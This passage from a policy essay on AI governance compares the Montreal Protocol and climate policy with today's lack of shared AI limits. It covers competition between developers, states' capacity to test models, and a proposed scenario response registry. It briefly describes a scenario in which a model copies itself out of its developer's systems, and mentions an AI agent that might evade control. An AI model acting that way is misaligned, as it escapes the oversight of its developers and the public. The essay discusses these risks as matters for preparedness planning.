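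If competition is the obstacle, we would expect companies to support rules that bind their rivals and to avoid binding only themselves. Amodei's request for laws that cover every developer fits this well. So does a provision, described in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview fits less well, since no rule required it. But the company may have given up less than it seems, because it could still supply the model to selected partners. Competition is a strong explanation for the lack of burdensome commitments, but it doesn't rule out every unilateral one.

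### Preparing for failure together

Companies' safety policies mostly cover what each company will do to prevent harm from its own models. Mengesha argues that they neglect how companies, governments and others would act together when prevention fails. In one of the paper's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself. Cloud providers might have to decide whether to shut down customers' machines, and other developers might have to decide whether to stop similar work. Nobody has agreed what to call such an event, who should alert whom, or what each party would do next.

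Other fields have worked out parts of their responses in advance. The International Health Regulations set a deadline for countries to report certain outbreaks, and the nuclear industry has a common scale for classifying accidents.

Preparation of this kind is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, so each company is tempted to leave it to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough in total to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the danger and preferred to cooperate.

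Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Reviewers would then look for gaps and conflicting plans. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing resources, and those that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

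The main attraction of a registry is that participants needn't agree on how likely each emergency is. A registry could also start in one country, or between two. But the idea is untested, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out. Regular joint exercises would expose some of these plans.

### Values and the capacity to test

If differences between states were the main obstacle, states with similar values and good testing capacity should have agreed on limits by now, while the others held back.

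The second half of this prediction is fairly accurate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It cites a UN count that found 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. A government that can't test a model has to take someone else's word that it complies with a rule. Such a government may reasonably care more about getting access and expertise, which many delegations asked for in Geneva.

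States also disagree about who should have authority over the science. According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to give the UN panel some guidance and have a larger role in nominating its members, while rich countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel.

Differences in capacity explain why a worldwide agreement is hard, but not why the best-equipped governments haven't made a smaller one. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU have similar political systems and access to expert evaluators, yet they have no common limit.

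### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone loss over Antarctica, though people often cite it as a case of scientific agreement coming first. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British researchers reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Scientists who went there in 1986 concluded only that chemistry "probably plays an important role" in it (quoted in Morris, 2021, *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*).

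Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The same day, a research aircraft collected some of the most compelling evidence that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, according to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. Two weeks later, The Press (1987), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that NASA scientists thought it premature to speculate about the hole's global implications. Benedick, a US negotiator, dates the proof of CFCs' role to March 1988.

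According to another account published by NOAA, the expedition's results immediately affected the Montreal meeting. Delegates may well have heard early findings, but a measurement made on the day of signing can't have shaped the text.

The negotiators did, however, have evidence of the danger. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes a detailed international review from 1986 that found continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. Scientists had therefore broadly accepted the danger, but had not settled what was causing the ozone hole.

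The Montreal Protocol's cuts to CFCs were unusually cheap relative to their benefits. US officials estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. They expected $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country joined, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. European governments preferred to "wait and learn", and the United Kingdom had a large CFC producer to protect. The agreed cut of 50% was a compromise between an American proposal for 95% and a European one for a freeze. Trade sanctions discouraged countries from breaking the rules, and a fund helped poorer countries to comply.

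The CFC industry was also small. Five firms in four countries dominated production, and cheap substitutes were becoming available (Grundmann 2018, *Ozone and climate governance*). In 1990, when the evidence was much stronger, governments agreed to phase out several CFCs completely.

### Climate: findings without matching policy

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. The 1992 climate convention contained no numerical limits on emissions, largely because the United States resisted them. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for richer countries in 1997, seven years after the first assessment, but it took effect only in 2005, without the United States. The Paris Agreement, reached in 2015, 25 years after the first assessment, covers nearly every country but lets each choose its own target.

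Sunstein argues that costs explain much of the difference between the responses to ozone depletion and climate change. American analyses found that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States far more than the country would gain. Critics thought these analyses understated the benefits, but the analyses still influenced the American decision on the treaty.

The two cases suggest that full scientific agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for policy. Governments limited CFCs before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, but did much less about climate change even after repeated IPCC reports. Governments probably do need some agreement that a danger is plausible, since few would restrict an industry without it. Casper and Mindermann do not claim that scientific progress is sufficient for managing AI's risks, or even that it is the main bottleneck.

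### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success: clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and economic arrangements for who would pay. The scientific consensus was less clear than that when the protocol was signed in September 1987. The paper adds that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more diverse actors and creates more immediate competition.

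The point about actors applies to AI users in general, but less to frontier development, which looks more like the CFC industry. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that single companies hold at least 80% of the world market at several steps in making advanced chips. Governments could therefore control some of the inputs to frontier development, as they controlled CFC production.

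Officials would have more trouble deciding what to measure for AI than for CFCs. They can count tonnes of CFCs, but AI has no comparable unit of danger. The nearest equivalent is training computation, but a fixed limit on it becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. Finding a safe substitute is also harder. A refrigerator can run on another chemical, but a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

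Grundmann calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem, with an identifiable solution, and climate change a "wicked" one, in which people disagree even about what would count as success. He therefore warns against "learning from Montreal", but suggests that governments can split a wicked problem into smaller, tamer ones. Some AI risks already look tame, such as the weakness in widely used cryptography, for which replacement standards exist. Nobody has a comparable solution for an AI agent that might evade control.

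Three years without joint limits is also a short delay by historical standards. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. But a delay that was tolerable for ozone could be too long for AI, because if AI agents keep improving at the rate the UN panel cites, the length of tasks they can complete will double five to nine times in three years.

### The case for caution

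Someone could accept all of this and still think governments are right to hold back. The UN panel writes that evidence of how well governance instruments work "remains thin". Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A law that relied on these tests could give false assurance, lock in poor methods and impose costs on small developers.

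The history of ozone gives this view some support. In 1982, members of the US delegation said they would not have banned CFCs in aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since. The case for action seemed to have weakened, and only later became much stronger. A government that acts on every early warning will sometimes pay for protection it doesn't need.

This is a good argument against expensive rules that are hard to reverse, such as a permanent licensing system, but a much weaker one against incident reports, outside access to models and small trials of a rule, because these would supply the missing evidence. Government B needs to know how well independent testing works. It won't learn this by studying the danger alone, or by waiting if nobody tries the testing or developers keep the results to themselves.

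Governments can also adopt a rule before they are sure and correct it later. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol began with a partial cut in ozone-depleting chemicals, arranged regular scientific reviews and tightened the limits within three years. An AI rule could include similar reviews, or expire unless governments renewed it. This approach depends on the first serious failure being small enough to learn from, and on governments strengthening the rule when evidence shows it is too weak, which they did quickly for ozone and slowly for the climate.
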